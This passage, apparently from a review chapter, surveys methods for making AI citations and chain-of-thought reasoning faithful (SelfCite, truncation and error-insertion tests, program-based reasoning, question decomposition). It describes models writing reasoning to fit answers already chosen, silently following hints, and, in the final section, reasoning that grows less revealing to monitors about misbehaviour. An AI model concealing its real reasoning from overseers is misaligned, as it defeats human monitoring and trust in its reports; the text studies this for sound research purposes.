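Some researchers have turned removal into a reward for better citations. In the method of Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, a citation should be necessary, so that removing the cited sentences makes the statement less likely, and sufficient, so that keeping only those sentences leaves it likely. Write r for the statement, C for the full text and E for the cited sentences. The reward adds the two effects:

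[ln p(r | C) − ln p(r | C without E)] + [ln p(r | E) − ln p(r | C)] = ln p(r | E) − ln p(r | C without E).

Suppose the statement has probability 0.8 given the full text, 0.2 without the cited sentences, and 0.6 given only those sentences. The necessity term is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 and the sufficiency term is ln(0.6 / 0.8) = −0.29, so the reward is their sum, 1.10.

The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that another group had trained to cite sentences in long documents. For each statement, they generated ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer such citations instead gave 77.9, and combining both steps gave 79.1.

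A model could take a shortcut by citing more sentences, because a longer citation is more likely to include everything necessary. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations so that the preferred ones were not longer. On one dataset, citations averaged 106 tokens with an F1 of 71.5 after this training, compared with 153 tokens and 60.5 when no sentences were added.

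Although the reward depends on causal effects, Chuang and colleagues evaluated the result by asking GPT-4o whether the cited sentences support the statement. They didn't run a planting test or alter the sources. The gains therefore show that the reward leads to more correct citations, but whether it improves faithfulness is untested.

The reward is also least informative where post-rationalization is most likely. If the model has memorized a fact, the statement might have probability 0.95 with only the cited sentences and 0.94 without them, for a reward of 0.01. Every possible citation then scores about the same. The preferred and rejected examples also contain the same statements, so training improves the model's choice of citations for what it has written but doesn't make it rely more on the documents when writing.

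*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to search for the paper that a human author cited in a given passage. It treats this task as a stand-in for identifying the source, one stage of faithful attribution. The reward depends only on whether the model finds the right paper. Since someone else wrote the passage, success doesn't show that the model would cite the sources of its own statements.

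Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planting test during reinforcement learning. The program would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage, run the model again and penalise the model if the citation moved. This would take little compute and wouldn't need another model as judge, but they haven't tried it. A model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage, while still answering from memory and finding a supporting document afterwards.

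## Making the answer depend on written reasoning

A language model can settle on an answer and then write reasoning that leads to it, just as it can answer from memory and then find a source. Developers often have a model write out its steps first, called a *chain of thought*, because this improves its answers to hard problems. But the question is still in the model's input when it answers, so it can ignore the steps. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) shows a maths problem to which a model answered 0, a number that appears nowhere in its reasoning.

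### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written steps, using a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find the share of the whole population that owns at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%.

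In the *truncation* test, a program cuts the reasoning after each sentence in turn and asks the model to answer from the question and the remaining reasoning. In the *error-insertion* test, a second model rewrites one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continues from there. In one example, the mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% is closer.

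The truncation score is the share of answers that differ from the original, averaged over the length of the reasoning. Suppose a model gives its original answer 40% of the time with no reasoning, 60% after one sentence, 90% after two and 100% after the third and last. Its answer differs about 27% of the time on average, so its score is about 0.27.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Truncation score | Error score |
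|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exams (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers depended on its written steps for algebra but almost not at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without them. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, then, the answer depends on the written steps mainly when the model can't solve the problem without them.

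### Running the reasoning as a program

In Lyu and colleagues' method, the language model translates the question into a program, and a solver, which is ordinary software, runs the program to produce the answer.

One school maths problem concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she earn a day? In the researchers' format, the translation would look roughly like this:

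```
# 1. How many eggs do the ducks lay? (support: "16 eggs a day")
eggs = 16
# 2. How many does Janet use? (support: "eats 3, bakes with 4")
used = 3 + 4
# 3. How many does she sell? (depends on 1 and 2)
sold = eggs - used
# 4. How much does she earn? (depends on 3, support: "$2 each")
income = sold * 2
```

The solver, here a Python interpreter, gets 7 for `used`, 9 for `sold` and 18 for `income`. If a reader changes the 3 to a 5, the answer has to become (16 − 9) × 2 = 14.

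The program is a true bottleneck, and the interpreter treats the minus sign as a reader would. Ordinary written reasoning guarantees neither. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that works out the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It wrongly writes that the third side is 16, then adds 13 without noting the change and gets the correct total, 30. An interpreter would have used the 16 and returned 33, a wrong answer that any reader could trace to the written mistake.

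The assurance doesn't extend to the comments, which the interpreter skips, so it doesn't help a reader who can't follow Python and relies on the comments instead. Lyu and colleagues did not force the comments to match the code in their main experiments, and leaving them out made little difference to accuracy on maths problems.

The program also doesn't show why the model wrote it. A model that had already worked out the answer could write `income = 18`, or choose steps that produce 18. Lyu and colleagues say that the translation stage is "still opaque".

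*Logic-LM* (2023) applies the same design to logic problems and describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This confuses faithfulness with correctness. If the model leaves out the baking, the program returns $26 but is still an accurate record of how the solver reached that answer.

The solver also can't check the facts that the model supplies. To determine whether a pear would sink in water, the model recalls the densities of pears and water, and the solver compares them. If the model had instead started from the answer that pears float and then generated a density to fit it, the program could be identical.

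In the 2023 experiments, Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI has since withdrawn, solved 72.3% of the school maths problems in GSM8K when its programs were run to produce the answers. It solved 63.3% with an ordinary chain of thought and 19.6% when it answered directly. When Codex wrote the program but had to state the answer itself, accuracy fell by 50.8 points, to about the level of answering directly. Codex had therefore probably not worked out most of the answers before writing the programs. This may not hold for a model that can do the arithmetic without writing it out.

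The design was less useful for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that mostly test knowledge. Accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary chain of thought. When the answer was right, human judges found the reasoning fully correct only 66.7% of the time, compared with more than 90% for maths. In one case, the model correctly answered a question about Karachi and Alexander the Great after writing that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

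### Hiding the question

Many questions are hard to turn into a program. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, keep the reasoning in ordinary language and take away the question instead:

1. The model reads the question and writes its reasoning, up to a fixed length (100 tokens for GSM8K).
2. A program removes the question.
3. The same model predicts the answer from the reasoning alone.

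The name comes from Markov processes, in which the next step depends only on the present state. Here the state is the text.

During training, the model earns a reward of

ln P(right answer | reasoning) − ln P₀(right answer | reasoning₀),

where the second term comes from the original, untrained model and its own reasoning. If the trained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the original gives it 0.2, the reward is ln(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10. A penalty for drifting away from the original model keeps the reasoning close to ordinary prose.

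The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way, and trained a second version that could still see the question when it answered.

| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Short maths problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Harder science questions (ARC) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
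| Exam questions (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |

On MMLU, the untrained model scored below the 25% that guessing would give, so some of the gain from training probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. Comparing the last two columns is fairer. Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, with most of the loss on MMLU. On GSM8K, a simpler training method reached 62.2% with the question hidden, so hiding it may lower the score there by only about a point.

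Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting tokens or replacing characters. On the science questions, the version that couldn't see the question lost 25 points more accuracy than the version that could. Part of this gap is inevitable, because a model that receives only the reasoning must fail when the reasoning is gone.

The addition task is more informative. Replacing 20% of the characters in the text made about half of the correct answers wrong in both versions, and the version that could see the question was slightly more sensitive to damage overall. Presumably neither version could add fifteen numbers without writing down the running totals, so the answer depended on the text even when the question was visible.

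How the model gets from the question to the reasoning remains opaque. Viteri and colleagues claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer. They acknowledge that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a derivation to match, but think the length limit and the penalty make this unlikely. Neither seems likely to prevent it, because an answer fits easily into 100 tokens and "so she earns 18 dollars" is ordinary prose.

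They also found that Llama's trained reasoning helped other models, including the old and small GPT-2, predict the answers. This is good evidence that the text is useful to models other than the one that wrote it. But a text that just stated the answer would help GPT-2 too.

### Answering the parts separately

If a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a question, an ordinary chain of thought can drift towards B without mentioning the hint. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* by keeping the original question away from most of the reasoning.

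Suppose the question is whether the Shins formed before Paramore. The model writes two subquestions, asking when each band formed. The program then gives the model each subquestion separately, and the model answers 1996 and 2004. It can use these answers to write further subquestions. Once it has enough answers, it receives the full list of subquestions and answers, and answers yes. A hint in the original question can't affect the dates unless a subquestion repeats it.

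The researchers used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 to compare this method with two others. One was ordinary chain of thought. The other also used subquestions, but the model wrote and answered them all in a single text with the original question in view.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions together | Subquestions apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
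| Truncation score (out of 100) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong hint | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separating the subquestions clearly made the answers depend more on the text, but it lowered accuracy by about four points. The last row also shows that listing subquestions doesn't by itself protect against a hint. When everything was in one text, the hint did more damage than it did to an ordinary chain of thought.

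Even with separate contexts, a wrong hint lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. The model sees the hint when it chooses the subquestions. It sees the hint again in the final step, which receives the original question along with the subanswers, and this gives the hint a side channel to the answer. Sometimes the subanswers supported more than one option and the model still chose the right one, so its choice must have depended on something other than the subanswers.

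Hiding the question from the final step would close the side channel, but it would not explain the choice of subquestions. A model already biased towards B could generate only subquestions about facts that support B, and every subanswer might still be true.

### When meaningless text is load-bearing

Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which adding a row of dots before the answer let models solve problems they had previously failed. The dots gave the models extra positions at which to compute. Removing the dots would make the answers worse, so they are load-bearing, but they don't explain the answers. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots, and the experiments that did find one worked best with special training. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which models trained on random or corrupted reasoning steps performed about as well as models trained on correct ones.

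Even sensible text can affect the answer for the wrong reason. Lanham and colleagues note that the last steps of a chain of reasoning almost always state the answer. A model could choose option D before reasoning, write four plausible sentences ending in "the correct answer is D", and then copy the letter. Changing the letter in the text would change the output, so the reasoning would seem to matter even though it didn't lead to the choice. Similarly, a selector can classify a review before choosing which words to show. Text can also carry information that readers don't see, though accuracy barely changed when Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the reasoning.

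Editing the reasoning has the same weaknesses as blanking out part of an image or removing a cited source. Barez and colleagues point out that the answer may change only because the altered text is unfamiliar, or stay the same because the model can reach it another way internally.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much individual reasoning steps influence the answer. They put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and recorded how far the right answer's score exceeded the highest score of any wrong answer. If this lead fell from 4 to 1, the influence was 75%. A negative value means the change made the model more confident in the right answer.

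On GSM8K, the average influence was about 96% for two models, Llama and DeepSeek, and 61.5% for a third, Gemma. The researchers also used logic puzzles about invented creatures, with rules such as "every wumpus is a zumpus". Gemma got 99% of these right, but its average influence was −52.5%. Ye and colleagues conclude that its reasoning was written to fit an answer it already had. That is plausible, but the reasoning still strongly affected Gemma's confidence, in the opposite direction from the one a reader would expect.

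Their best-known claim is less secure. They report that steps stop mattering after a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the text. They place this horizon at the step with the most influence, but in their results that step falls within the range for only three of the nine model-task combinations. On the logic puzzles, it is the last step for two of the three models. The test also deletes all later steps, so the researchers acknowledge that a weak effect near the end may just mean the earlier steps were already enough. All three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

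### Problems solved without writing

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A month earlier, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If so, this ability will probably keep growing as models improve, even if no one trains for it.

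The reasoning that models do write down may also be less revealing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had already warned that changes in training or scale could make written reasoning less useful for spotting misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

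Many researchers have nevertheless built on the assumption that written reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument relied on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

Barez and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that, when a task is hard enough, a model needs the written steps to compute the answer. The addition task supports this view, since the models clearly needed their running totals. But what counts as hard enough depends on the model. School maths was hard enough for Codex in 2023, and a builder has to check whether it still is for the model in use.

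An easy check is to have the model answer without writing any reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did. If it gives the same answers, the solver or the hidden question still controls the final step, but the text may not show how the model reached the answer. A model that can answer immediately that Janet earns $18 can still write the program, and the interpreter will compute 18 from it.
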